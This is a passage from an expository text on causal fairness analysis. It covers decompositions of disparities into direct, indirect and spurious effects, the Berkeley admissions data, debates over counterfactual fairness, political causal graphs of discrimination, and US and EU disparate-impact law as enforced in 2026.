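| P(D₀ = 1 given A = 1) | Members of group 1, had they belonged to group 0 |
| P(D₀(M₁) = 1 given A = 1) | Members of group 1 with their own mediators, treated as group 0 |
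| P(D₁ = 1 given A = 1) | Group 1 as it is |

Moving down the table, the change from each rate to the next is the spurious effect, then the indirect effect, then the direct effect. The three must add up to the whole gap. Zhang and Bareinboim call this sum the causal explanation formula. (They define the direct effect for the reverse change, from group 1 to group 0, and subtract it, which comes to the same thing.)

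Nobody can observe the two middle rates. If the graph omits no common cause, however, ordinary frequencies are enough to calculate each part:

Spurious = Σ P(D = 1 | A = 0, m, c) P(m | A = 0, c) [P(c | A = 1) − P(c | A = 0)]

Indirect = Σ P(D = 1 | A = 0, m, c) [P(m | A = 1, c) − P(m | A = 0, c)] P(c | A = 1)

Direct = Σ [P(D = 1 | A = 1, m, c) − P(D = 1 | A = 0, m, c)] P(m | A = 1, c) P(c | A = 1)

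The sums run over all values of the mediators and common causes. In each line, the square brackets contain the one thing that changes. In a linear model, the analyst can instead multiply the coefficients along each path. If the analyst could observe W in the three-point example, the direct effect on the score would be −1 and the indirect effect would be −2 × 1 = −2.

A gap near zero can hide large effects. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, hiring rates in the two groups differed by less than a percentage point, although the direct and indirect effects were each about 80 points and cancelled each other out. Splitting a gap into these effects also helps predict what a reform would do. In another simulation with a 35-point gap, about 23 points were spurious, 7 direct and 5 indirect, so a ban on direct discrimination would have left a gap of about 28 points.

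Researchers disagree about whether a spurious effect can be discriminatory. Zhang and Bareinboim imagine a company that hires solely on education, in a society where education makes people less religious. The company rarely hires believers, but religion causes none of the refusals. Mitchell and colleagues note that causal definitions of fairness permit such paths because they are not effects of the protected attribute. Zhang and Bareinboim say such paths can be discriminatory, and give the example of redlining, in which a bank refuses to serve certain areas, which have a different racial make-up from the rest of the city. Kusner and colleagues would instead protect more attributes. They say that if a mother's race affects both her child's race and the decision, the mother's race should be protected too.

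In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) call this four-part graph the *standard fairness model*. An analyst only has to sort the variables into the four sets, not decide how the mediators affect one another. For the COMPAS risk score, they treat age and sex as common causes, and juvenile offences, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge as mediators. They link the direct effect to the American legal doctrine of disparate treatment, and the indirect and spurious effects to disparate impact, except where a variable is necessary to the business.

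Zhang and Bareinboim point out that the standard model fits any joint distribution of its variables, so no data on those variables could refute it. Its main assumption, that no hidden cause connects the sets, must therefore be justified on other grounds. When an analyst cannot make that assumption, the method in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) can be used to calculate a range for each effect instead of a single figure.

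### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44 percent of the 8,442 men and 35 percent of the 4,321 women who applied to its graduate programmes in 1973. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined the decisions department by department and found no pattern of discrimination against women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants.

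Researchers usually work with a smaller version of the data, which covers the six largest departments:

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| 2 | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| 3 | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| 4 | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| 5 | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| 6 | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

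The explanation formula applies with men as group 0, department as the only mediator and no common causes. If each department had admitted women at its rate for men, 555 of the 1,835 women would have got in, or 30.2 percent. The indirect effect is therefore −14.3 percentage points. The departments actually admitted 557 women, so the direct effect is +0.1 points and choice of department accounts for the entire gap.

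The size of the direct effect depends on whose department choices the analyst holds fixed. If the departments had admitted men at their rates for women, 1,389 men would have got in instead of 1,198, a difference of 7 percentage points in favour of women. Most of that difference comes from department 1, where few women applied but were admitted at a much higher rate than men. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, note that the direct effect can be zero on average even when one department favours men and another favours women.

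A direct effect near zero is not enough to determine whether the outcome was fair. Loftus and colleagues note that Bickel's team also said women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Someone who accepts department choice as a resolving variable will find nothing wrong with the admissions. Strict counterfactual fairness also counts the indirect effect, and Bhadane and colleagues show that in this graph this criterion implies demographic parity, which the admissions fail.

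The overall gap alone is not enough to distinguish these positions from a charge of open discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim construct two models of a university with arts and science departments. In both, half of the women and 70 percent of the men apply to science. The first university admits 10 percent of arts applicants and 80 percent of science applicants, regardless of sex. The second admits 10 percent of women and 24 percent of men, regardless of department. Both have a gap of 14 percentage points, but only the second discriminates directly. Anyone with records of department choice could tell the two apart by comparing men's and women's admission rates within each department.

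That comparison can fail if something unrecorded affects both where people apply and whether they get in. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection with Bickel in the 1970s, using state of residence as his example. Preparation could have the same effect. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a science department, and women tend to apply only if they are confident and well prepared. Of the women, 80 are well prepared, against 50 of the men. The department admits 80 percent of well-prepared men and 20 percent of the other men, 50 in all. It admits 60 percent of well-prepared women and 10 percent of the other women, also 50 in all. The admission rates are equal although the department is harder on women at both levels of preparation. Department choice is a collider here because sex and preparation both affect it, so comparing applicants within a department creates a link between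 sex and preparation.

Bhadane and colleagues tested the Berkeley data while allowing for such a hidden cause, provided it is unrelated to sex. Their reasoning starts from the assumption that sex has no direct effect. Applicants then fall into those whom department m would admit and those whom it would refuse, in the same proportions among men and women. The men who apply to m and get in all belong to the admissible part. The women who apply to m and are turned away all belong to the other part. Since the two parts make up 100 percent, for every department and either ordering of the sexes

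P(M = m, D = 1 | A = a) + P(M = m, D = 0 | A = a′) ≤ 1

Given the other assumptions, a violation of the inequality would prove direct discrimination. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of admission probabilities consistent with the six-department data, and none violated it. They conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these data.

That result reflects the weakness of the test more than anything the departments did. In the table, the largest such sum for applicants of opposite sexes is 26 percent. If every department had admitted all of its men and none of its women, the largest sum would still have been only 44 percent, and the test would have detected nothing, because no department attracted a large enough share of applicants. The matching limits on the direct effect are just as loose. In department 1, being a woman could have changed an applicant's chance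 of admission by anything from −84 to +80 percentage points. A useful answer would need some limit on how strongly the hidden cause could act.

### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to demographic parity?

The Berkeley result is an instance of a broader claim by Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), who argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the causal model adds little to the requirement of equal decision rates. One direction of their proof, that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, is short. A counterfactually fair model relies on latent variables that are independent of group membership, so its predictions are also independent of group membership, as demographic parity requires.

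To prove the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter take any model that meets demographic parity and define its prediction as the latent variable. A new model then returns that variable as its output. Because the prediction is independent of the group, the latent variable meets the formal requirement, and changing the group leaves the output unchanged.

Ricardo Silva, who helped propose counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He accepts that a strict form of counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a simple graph, but rejects the claim that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. A causal model is supposed to describe how the world produced the data, and an analyst who gets the model wrong can satisfy demographic parity without counterfactual fairness.

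In the earlier example, applicants earn $40,000, $60,000 or $80,000 in group 0 and $20,000 less in group 1. Suppose a lender approves the richest third of group 0 and the poorest third of group 1. Approval rates are equal, but an applicant in group 1 who earns $20,000 would have earned $40,000 in group 0 and been refused. Under Rosenblatt and Witter's construction, this rule counts as counterfactually fair only because the construction replaces the equation for income with the lender's own decision.

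The mathematics on both sides is sound. Rosenblatt and Witter say openly that they choose the causal model after seeing the predictor, and they acknowledge an opposite result when the model is chosen first. Silva is right that the model-first case is the one that matters, because if lenders can make up the causal model, the criterion places no limit on individual decisions beyond equal rates.

Rosenblatt and Witter's practical point survives this reply. They compared three methods from Kusner and colleagues' paper with simple alternatives on law school data. One alternative rescales each group's scores to the overall average and spread:

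new score = μ + σ × (old score − μₐ) / σₐ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for everyone, and μₐ and σₐ those for group a. Two simple methods did better than all three causal ones on fairness, accuracy and speed. They also kept the order of people within each group, which the causal methods often scrambled. In the three-point example this rescaling ranks applicants exactly as the counterfactually fair score X + 3A does. A lender who believes that group membership shifts everyone's score equally, and who objects to the entire shift, can therefore skip the causal model. Someone who objects to only part of the gap cannot.

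### Policies that nobody would choose

Nilforoshan and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences*. They consider a college whose stakeholders disagree about how much academic preparation and diversity matter, but none of whom sees either as a drawback. They prove that for almost every population of applicants, there is another policy the college could adopt that every stakeholder would prefer to one constrained by common causal definitions of fairness. The constraint can force the college to pass over the better prepared of two applicants from the same group, even though every stakeholder would rather admit that applicant, since the choice does not affect diversity.

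One prominent definition has a more extreme result, which is that the college must give everyone the same chance of admission. Suppose the college knows only each applicant's group and test score. Among people in group 1 who score 600, some would have scored 610 in group 0 and others 650, depending on circumstances nobody recorded. The definition requires their chance of admission to equal the average of the chances they would have had with those other scores. An average can equal the highest chance the college gives anyone only if every chance in it is equally high. So for people whose group and score give them the highest chance, all the other scores they might have had must carry that same chance. The same argument then applies to each of those scores, and eventually to every score that such changes can reach.

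This collapse into a lottery depends on the equations. In the three-point example, a score of 7 in group 1 corresponds only to a score of 10 in group 0, so there is no averaging, and the rule based on X + 3A is fair while still favouring higher scores.

The broader objection concerns what a decision should aim for. Kusner and colleagues hold that if group membership affects the outcome Y, a decision should be based on the nearest substitute for Y that group membership does not affect, rather than on Y itself. On this view, admitting people with weaker preparation is not a flaw in a policy if discrimination weakened their preparation. This answer is persuasive where the records understate what people can do, but less so where conditions really left someone unprepared, because she may fail if a college admits her without extra teaching.

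### Race and sex as causes

All these methods treat group membership as a variable that one could change while the rest of the model stays in place. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, deny that sex works like this. To draw an arrow from sex to department choice is to assume that sex is a trait that exists before its social effects. In their view, many of these supposed effects, such as expectations about suitable fields of study, are part of what it means to be a woman in a given society. If so, the question of which department a woman would have chosen as a man, with everything else about society unchanged, is not well defined. They propose that analysts model what constitutes a group, and then argue about which ways of acting on that meaning are wrong.

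Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They regard "sex" or "race" in a graph as shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, which might be possible individually even if not all together. For example, researchers can randomise the names on job applications, which changes the race that an employer perceives. Kusner and colleagues consider it "counterproductive" to deny that race and sex can be causes, because without a plausible causal chain from group to outcome, no one could say that the unfairness is real.

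The reply works well for direct effects. An experiment that varies applicants' names can measure how an employer responds to perceived race without settling what race is. The reply works less well for the long path through schooling, income and choice of career, because no experiment changes one of these and leaves the others alone. Strict counterfactual fairness depends on that path. An analyst who accepts Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument can still measure how a department treats men and women with similar files, but cannot attribute the remaining gap to a single cause.

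### Comparing a generative model with the world

A conventional lending model replaces only the decision step of the data-generating process. The applicants' incomes and credit histories still come from the real world. A language model that writes about people can generate all of these itself, and can also determine how income or education depends on race. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) extends the decomposition to this case by adding a switch to the standard fairness model. For each set of variables, the switch determines whether the values come from real data or from the generative model.

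Plečko started with real survey data and replaced one mechanism at a time with a language model's. In the first modified dataset, the people and their circumstances were real and the model supplied only the outcome. In the next it also supplied the mediators, and in the last it supplied everything. Calculating the direct, indirect and spurious effects at each stage shows which replaced mechanism changed which path. To obtain the model's data, Plečko might ask it for a story about a white woman aged 24 that mentions her education, her income and whether she smokes marijuana every month, then use another language model to extract the answers.

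The experiments covered ten open-weight models and three American surveys from 2023, with 8,192 people from each survey. They compared white people with Black or Hispanic people on monthly marijuana use and diabetes, and men with women on earning less than $50,000 a year. Where a real causal path worked against the disadvantaged group, the models exaggerated its effect in 15 to 44 percent of cases and reversed its direction in 7 to 44 percent, depending on the model. In most of the remaining cases, they understated the effect.

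Two models show how the errors differ by path. The table gives effects in percentage points. A positive figure means the path raises the rate of marijuana use or diabetes among Black and Hispanic people relative to white people.

| Model and outcome | Path | In the survey | With the model's mechanisms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B, marijuana use | Direct | −3.8 | +4.3 |
| | Indirect | +0.2 | −0.4 |
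| | Spurious | +1.8 | +6.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, diabetes | Direct | +5.7 | −1.8 |
| | Indirect | +2.7 | −6.3 |
| | Spurious | −5.2 | −1.6 |

Gemma's data used people's real race, age and sex and the model supplied the rest, while Qwen supplied everything. Gemma's stories reproduce a stereotype about drug use that the survey contradicts. Qwen errs in the opposite direction, hiding a real health disadvantage. Models from the same developer were no more alike in their errors than models from different developers, although a comparison of ten models could easily have missed a moderate resemblance.

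The results depend on the same assumptions as any other use of the standard fairness model. Someone must sort the variables into mediators and common causes, and hidden causes could distort the effects estimated from the survey. If one group is less willing than another to admit to using marijuana, part of the difference between Gemma and the survey comes from label bias in the survey. When asked for a story, Gemma may also follow conventions of fiction that it would not follow when asked to estimate a risk.

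## Political beliefs about the cause of disparities, drawn as causal graphs

People who accept the same causal graph may still disagree about which of its paths are unfair, and in public debate that disagreement often follows party lines. Lam proposes drawing each political belief as its own causal graph, so policymakers on either side can see which assumption divides them.

### Internal and external causes

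The proposal starts from attribution theory, which studies how people explain what happens to themselves and others. Fritz Heider began this field of psychology in the 1950s, and Harold Kelley and Bernard Weiner later extended it. An internal attribution explains an outcome by a person's traits or behaviour, and an external attribution explains it by her circumstances. If a student does badly in an exam, someone who thinks she was lazy will consider the exam fair, while someone who thinks the teaching was poor will not. Lam holds that choosing between internal and external causes is enough to decide whether an outcome is unfair.

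Lam uses the theory to explain political disagreement about disparities between groups. In this account, people on the left tend to attribute disparities to external causes such as past discrimination, and so favour strong interventions such as affirmative action. People on the right tend to attribute them to internal causes, and so want decision-makers to ignore group membership. Lam concedes that the two kinds of cause are hard to separate in practice because they reinforce each other.

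Lam's base graph is the earlier lending graph, A → W → X → D → Y with an extra arrow from W to Y. It has no arrow from A to X, so the file measures creditworthiness equally well in both groups. Lam colours the parts of the graph that a given person believes to be biased. Red marks bias against the disadvantaged group and blue marks bias in its favour, and the colour spreads along the arrows to everything downstream.

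### Four policies, each with its critics

Suppose a lender's model, which does not use group membership, approves 80 percent of group 0 and 60 percent of group 1. Lam calls this policy *fairness through unawareness*. Someone who attributes the gap to internal causes sees no bias in the graph, while someone who attributes it to discrimination colours the arrow from A to W red, and the bias then passes through the file to the decision. For that second person, the policy is *covert discrimination* because it lets past mistreatment determine who gets a loan today.

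*Affirmative action* adds an arrow from A to D, because the lender takes A into account to offset the bias in the file, for instance by approving 70 percent of each group. Supporters still regard the outcome Y as biased, since the policy corrects the lender's decision but not anyone's ability to repay. People who think the file was unbiased call the policy *reverse discrimination* and expect it to harm the borrowers it favours when they default.

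A proposal called "algorithmic reparation" moves toward affirmative action. *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems* (Johnson, 2023) describes how its proponents would have redesigned a recruitment tool that Amazon developed in 2014. Amazon had tried to keep markers of social identity out of the tool, but trained it on ten years of records from a male-dominated industry, and signs that an applicant was a woman lowered her score. The proponents, who assume that discrimination is entrenched, would make gender a main variable and raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants.

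A lender could also use the arrow from A to D against the disadvantaged group, approving 90 percent of group 0 and 50 percent of group 1. Lam calls this *fairness through supremacism*. Its supporters believe that the disadvantaged group was favoured in the past and that the records therefore overstate its merit. Everyone else sees it as *overt discrimination*. In a well-known experiment, American employers treated résumés with Black-sounding names worse than identical ones with white-sounding names. Lam suggests that a belief in past favouritism might explain this result, but plain prejudice would explain it just as well.

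*Fairness through lottery* removes the arrow from X to D. The lender might approve 70 percent of all applicants at random, or treat everyone the same way. Lam thinks this helps people who belong to several disadvantaged groups, because every combination of race, sex and religion has the same approval rate. Someone who trusts the file will object that the lottery gives the disadvantaged group more loans than its creditworthiness warrants. Lam calls this *"no" discrimination* because the lender no longer distinguishes between applicants, yet this critic still thinks it favours a group.

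The table lists the criterion Lam attaches to each policy, its place on the political spectrum, and the signs of its direct, indirect and total effects. A plus means the effect favours the disadvantaged group.

| Policy | Political position | Criterion | Direct, indirect and total effect, to supporters | What critics call it | Direct, indirect and total effect, to critics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
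| Lottery | Far left | D independent of A and W | 0, cancels out, 0 | "No" discrimination | 0, +, + |
| Affirmative action | Left | D independent of A | +, −, 0 | Reverse discrimination | +, 0, + |
| Unawareness | Right | D independent of A given W | 0, 0, 0 | Covert discrimination | 0, −, − |
| Supremacism | Far right | D depends on A | −, +, 0 | Overt discrimination | −, 0, − |

Lam adds that unawareness treats similar individuals similarly but allows unequal approval rates, while affirmative action equalizes approval rates but treats similar individuals differently. A lottery meets both criteria, and supremacism meets neither.

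The criterion for far-right supremacism, that D depends on A, is too broad to identify it. A lender who ignores group membership also meets it if the approval rates are 80 percent for one group and 60 percent for the other.

### When ignoring group membership is not enough

Lam pairs unawareness with the criterion that D is independent of A given W, but the two coincide only if the features measure W without group-dependent error. In the three-point example, the scoring method took a point off everyone in group 1. Two applicants with a creditworthiness of 9.5 and no random error would therefore score 9.5 if in group 0 and 8.5 if in group 1. A lender who requires a score of 9 and ignores group membership would approve the first and refuse the second. Equally creditworthy people thus receive different decisions because of their group, even though the graph has no arrow from A to D.

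To meet the criterion, the lender must add a point to every score in group 1. This creates a positive direct effect of A on D, which Lam classifies as affirmative action. So anyone who wants equally qualified people to be treated equally, and believes the measurements are biased, has a reason to use group membership. The same conflict arose in Baumann's simulation of a faulty admission test. Lam avoids it by assuming that X measures W directly, and leaves proxies such as postcodes to separate work.

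Proxies matter because a model can often infer the group from other features. Ferrara therefore distinguishes deleting the protected attribute from treating groups equally, which requires that the way the model reaches its predictions not depend on group membership, even indirectly. Equal approval rates don't prove equal treatment either, because opposite effects can cancel out. To test for equal treatment, Ferrara records how much each feature contributed to each prediction, then trains a second model to predict people's groups from those contributions. If the second model does better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently.

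This standard is demanding enough to fail a lender whom Lam's right-wing observer considers entirely fair. Suppose a lender used only a perfect measure of creditworthiness. If the groups differed in creditworthiness, the contributions would differ too, and the second model could predict group membership from them. A failed test, like the disparity itself, therefore doesn't show whether the difference lies in the people or in the measurements.

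### What the plus and minus signs measure

Unawareness and covert discrimination have the same arrows, data and decisions, but Lam gives the indirect effect as zero for one and negative for the other. The formulas for splitting a disparity use only the graph and the data, so they cannot produce both answers.

Lam calls these signs *normative* effects and separately lists *positive* effects, which describe what happens regardless of anyone's beliefs about bias. In the short-term version of that list, unawareness has a negative total effect and affirmative action has a total effect of zero. Supremacism hurts the disadvantaged group twice, once directly and once through the file. The normative signs must therefore express something other than causation. This is clearest for the lottery, where critics see a positive indirect effect even though the lender has cut the arrow from X to D, so no effect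 can pass along that path.

We can interpret them by subtracting the gap that a person considers justified from the gap that a policy produces, though Lam does not do this. In the table, each gap is group 1's approval rate minus group 0's, in percentage points. The last three columns show how far each policy's gap is from the gap that each of three observers considers justified.

| Policy | Approval rates, groups 0 and 1 | Gap | If no gap is justified | If −20 is justified | If −40 is justified |
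| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery | 70% and 70% | 0 | 0 | +20 | +40 |
| Affirmative action | 70% and 70% | 0 | 0 | +20 | +40 |
| Unawareness | 80% and 60% | −20 | −20 | 0 | +20 |
| Supremacism | 90% and 50% | −40 | −40 | −20 | 0 |

This reproduces the signs of all eight of Lam's total effects. Each policy looks fair to the observer for whom the remainder is zero and discriminatory to the others. Their disagreement is then about how large a gap the differences between the groups would justify, a number that no causal graph contains.

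The subtraction also works for people who consider only part of the gap justified, a position for which Lam has no graph. An observer who considers half of the 20-point gap justified finds unawareness unfair to group 1 by 10 points and affirmative action unfair to group 0 by 10 points. She would prefer approval rates of about 75 and 65 percent. Yeom and Tschantz allow for such intermediate positions with their fraction α.

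### One axis and two explanations

Classifying causes as internal or external also leaves out where an external cause acts, and the success of affirmative action can depend on that. The unaware model refuses 40 of every 100 people in group 1. If harsh clerks recorded some of group 1's repayments as defaults, as in the earlier example, 20 of those 40 would repay. Ten extra approvals, chosen at random from the 40, would then lead to five defaults on average. If the records are accurate and worse schools or wages lowered people's ability to repay, all ten would default. Both explanations are external, but Lam's warning that affirmative action can harm borrowers applies much more strongly to unequal conditions than to faulty records.

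The positions also do not line up neatly from left to right. Lam's supremacists believe that favouritism, an external cause, has inflated the disadvantaged group's records, so they are not simply a more extreme version of the right-wing observer, who explains the gap by internal causes. Lotteries are not confined to the far left either. Oversubscribed charter schools in the United States commonly admit children by lottery, and many supporters of these schools are conservatives.

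People's beliefs about the cause of a disparity do not determine which remedy they support. Someone may blame bad schools for a gap in creditworthiness and still oppose using race in lending, because she would rather spend money on the schools. Someone else may think a gap has internal causes but still want a university to consider race in admissions, because students learn from a racially mixed class.

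Survey evidence supports the general direction of Lam's mapping. In the Pew Research Center's *The Partisan Divide on Political Values Grows Even Wider* (2017), 64 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans, including those who leaned towards each party, called discrimination the main reason many Black Americans could not get ahead. However, more than a third of Democrats did not give the answer Lam's scheme would predict.

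Pew also made people choose between discrimination and individual responsibility, which tends to sort them into two camps. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, respondents have answered yes or no to each of four explanations for Black people's worse jobs, income and housing: discrimination, too little chance of education, lack of motivation and less inborn ability. They can therefore blame both discrimination and a lack of motivation. Neither survey question covers how a lender or a college should decide, so the answers can't be used to test the link from explanation to policy.

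### Decision-makers with different causal models

Lam gives each political camp a graph, whereas *Toward A Causal Framework for Modeling Perception* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) gives each decision-maker a structural causal model. In this framework, *causal perception* occurs when two people receive the same information but their models yield probability distributions that differ by more than a chosen threshold. The disagreement is *structural* if their models have different arrows, and *parametrical* if the arrows are the same but their strengths differ.

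In the main example, two admissions officers must choose between applicants with equal scores from a college's prediction model. Both look at the applicants' postcodes and ask how an applicant would have done if she had grown up elsewhere. One associates admission tests with expensive tutoring, and so draws an arrow from neighbourhood to test results. The other does not, and thinks neighbourhood affects test results only through school grades. The officers reach different answers and may admit different applicants.

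Lam's observers can agree on every arrow and coefficient, even if one supports unawareness and another calls it covert discrimination. The distance between their causal models would then be zero. They disagree about what the group difference in W justifies, whereas the admissions officers disagree about how the world works. Political arguments about fairness usually contain both kinds of dispute, and evidence can help only with the factual one.

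*Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) implemented the idea using data on 1,000 German loan applicants. It fitted two causal models to 700 of them and applied both to the other 300. The models differed only in whether sex had a direct arrow to credit risk. Each model approved an applicant if the predicted probability of being a good risk was at least 70 percent.

| | With the arrow | Without the arrow |
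| --- | --- | --- |
| Women approved | 24.0% | 43.8% |
| Men approved | 83.3% | 60.8% |
| Chance of ranking a good risk above a bad one | 56.3% | 55.5% |
| Predicted change in approvals if all applicants were women instead of men | −45.0 points | +9.7 points |

The models' decisions differed for 65 of the 300 applicants, or 21.7 percent. In Lam's terms, using the model with the arrow is overt discrimination against women, and using the other is unawareness. Accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer either model. The strength of the arrow is also very uncertain. Álvarez's estimate was 0.383, but its 95 percent confidence interval extends down to about 0.003, which is practically no effect.

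Much of the disagreement comes from the cut-off. When Álvarez set everyone's sex to female or to male, the predicted probabilities of the two models typically differed by only 0.03 to 0.05. About 70 percent of applicants were good risks, so many predictions fell close to the cut-off, where a small shift changes the decision. The choice of measure also affects whether the two models count as perceiving the data differently. With a threshold of 0.1, a measure of how far the predictions moved gave 0.039, which is below the threshold, while a measure of how little the two sets of predictions overlapped gave 0.428, which is above it.

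Álvarez stresses that the two decision-makers are idealised computer models. Nobody asked loan officers what they believe, and the dataset's sex column combines sex with marital status. The experiment shows that one disputed arrow can change many decisions, but not that real officers disagree about it. Lam's graphs have even less empirical support, since Lam does not fit them to any data.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

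American law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate reason. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and later for age discrimination at work and for housing. The Court has never ruled on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main law against discrimination in lending, allows such claims.

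Like Plečko and Bareinboim, Lam maps the direct effect of A on D to disparate treatment, which here covers overt and reverse discrimination. The indirect effect maps to disparate impact, which covers covert and "no" discrimination. European law calls the two concepts direct and indirect discrimination.

A disparate-impact case in the United States has three steps, and Lam translates each into a question about the graph. First, a claimant shows that decisions differ between groups under a neutral policy. The business then defends the policy as necessary, which for Lam means arguing that the data it uses are causally related to W. Finally, the parties ask whether another model would serve the business with a smaller gap between groups. A lender can use this translation to see what evidence each step requires. An indirect effect alone is not illegal, since the policy may survive the second and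 third steps.

The mapping simplifies the law in other ways. A lottery gives every group the same approval rate, so anyone who sued over "no" discrimination would fail at the first step because they would have no gap to show. In Eva's example, a bank uses postcodes to exclude Black applicants. Its model has no arrow from race to decision, but the bank's intention makes this disparate treatment.

A direct effect can also be legal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act permits special purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to borrow, and lenders could long restrict these to a particular race or sex. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued in April 2026 bars lenders from restricting them by race, colour, national origin or sex. The rule changes the legal status of the arrow from A to D, but the arrow is drawn the same way in the graph.

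### Enforcement in late 2026

US federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which states a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB has since removed this liability from its lending regulations and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise it. The rule takes effect on 21 July 2026, though courts may not agree with the bureau's reading, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

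The Justice Department announced on 9 June 2026 that its lawyers had found the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional. They argued that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. In Lam's terms, employers would be adding a direct effect to cancel an indirect one. Under the lawyers' opinion, an employer can defend an aptitude test or a criminal-background check by showing that it is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. Claimants must prove that the specific practice caused the gap and name an equally effective alternative that would produce a smaller gap.

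The opinion also blurs the distinction between Lam's two legal columns. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the department's lawyers faulting the EEOC for not treating disparate impact as a means of uncovering intentional discrimination. In their view, an unequal result matters when it strongly suggests hidden intent. This resembles Fleisher's position that statistical criteria are only evidence, although Fleisher did not limit unfairness to intent.

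The EEOC has moved in the same direction. On 30 June it withdrew decades-old guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. By October it had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its hiring guidelines, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.

Other agencies have abandoned disparate impact too. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported the Transportation Department's decision in June. The Education Department followed in July and will now treat a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission did the same in August, arguing that such cases exceed its authority,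 according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule from the health department for programmes that receive federal money.

None of this repeals the statutes. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion does not amend the employment statute or end private and state-law claims. A rejected job applicant can therefore still sue over a test with unequal results, but can expect little help from the federal government. A rejected loan applicant is in a weaker position because the Supreme Court has not ruled that the credit statute allows such a claim.

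In the European Union, the legislation itself prohibits indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 bans an apparently neutral practice that would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. A claimant does not have to prove intent. The directive also lets member states adopt specific measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to race, so there too a direct effect of group membership may be lawful.

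## Drawing feedback with causal loop diagrams

Lam's four policies each describe a single round of decisions. But a refusal this year can leave an applicant with a thinner credit file next year, so a policy that seems fair today may widen or narrow the gap later. Lam uses causal loop diagrams to follow these effects, and concludes that unawareness looks worse in the short term and affirmative action worse in the long term.

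### Signs and loops

A plus link can also describe a decline, which often confuses beginners. The sign means only that two variables move in the same direction if nothing else changes, so "fewer loans lead to fewer repayments" is a plus link.

Counting the minus signs in a loop shows whether it is reinforcing or balancing, because each minus sign reverses the direction of a change. If the number is even, a rise in one variable leads around the loop to a further rise in that variable, so the loop is reinforcing. If the number is odd, the rise leads to a fall, so the loop is balancing.

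*Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) gives a lending example with one reinforcing loop and one balancing loop. In the reinforcing loop, which has no minus signs, a higher average credit score brings a group more loans and so more borrowers, whose payments raise the score further. In the balancing loop, which has one minus sign, more borrowers lead to more defaults, which lower the score and result in fewer loans. Both loops operate at once, and the diagram does not show which is stronger.

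### Three recurring patterns

Lam's diagram combines three "system archetypes", patterns of loops that recur in many settings. The management writer Peter Senge popularised them. The table applies the archetypes to a lender serving two groups, where group 0 starts with more loans.

| Pattern | Loop | Minus signs | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success to the successful | Group 0's share of loans → (+) its success → (+) its share of loans | 0 | Reinforcing |
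| | Group 0's share of loans → (−) group 1's success → (−) group 0's share of loans | 2 | Reinforcing |
| Limits to success | Group 0's success → (+) pressure on some limit → (−) group 0's success | 1 | Balancing |
| Shifting the burden | Gap → (+) use of group membership in decisions → (−) gap | 1 | Balancing, fast |
| | Gap → (+) effort to improve creditworthiness → (−) gap | 1 | Balancing, slow |
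| | Gap → (+) use of group membership → (−) effort to improve creditworthiness → (−) gap | 2 | Reinforcing |

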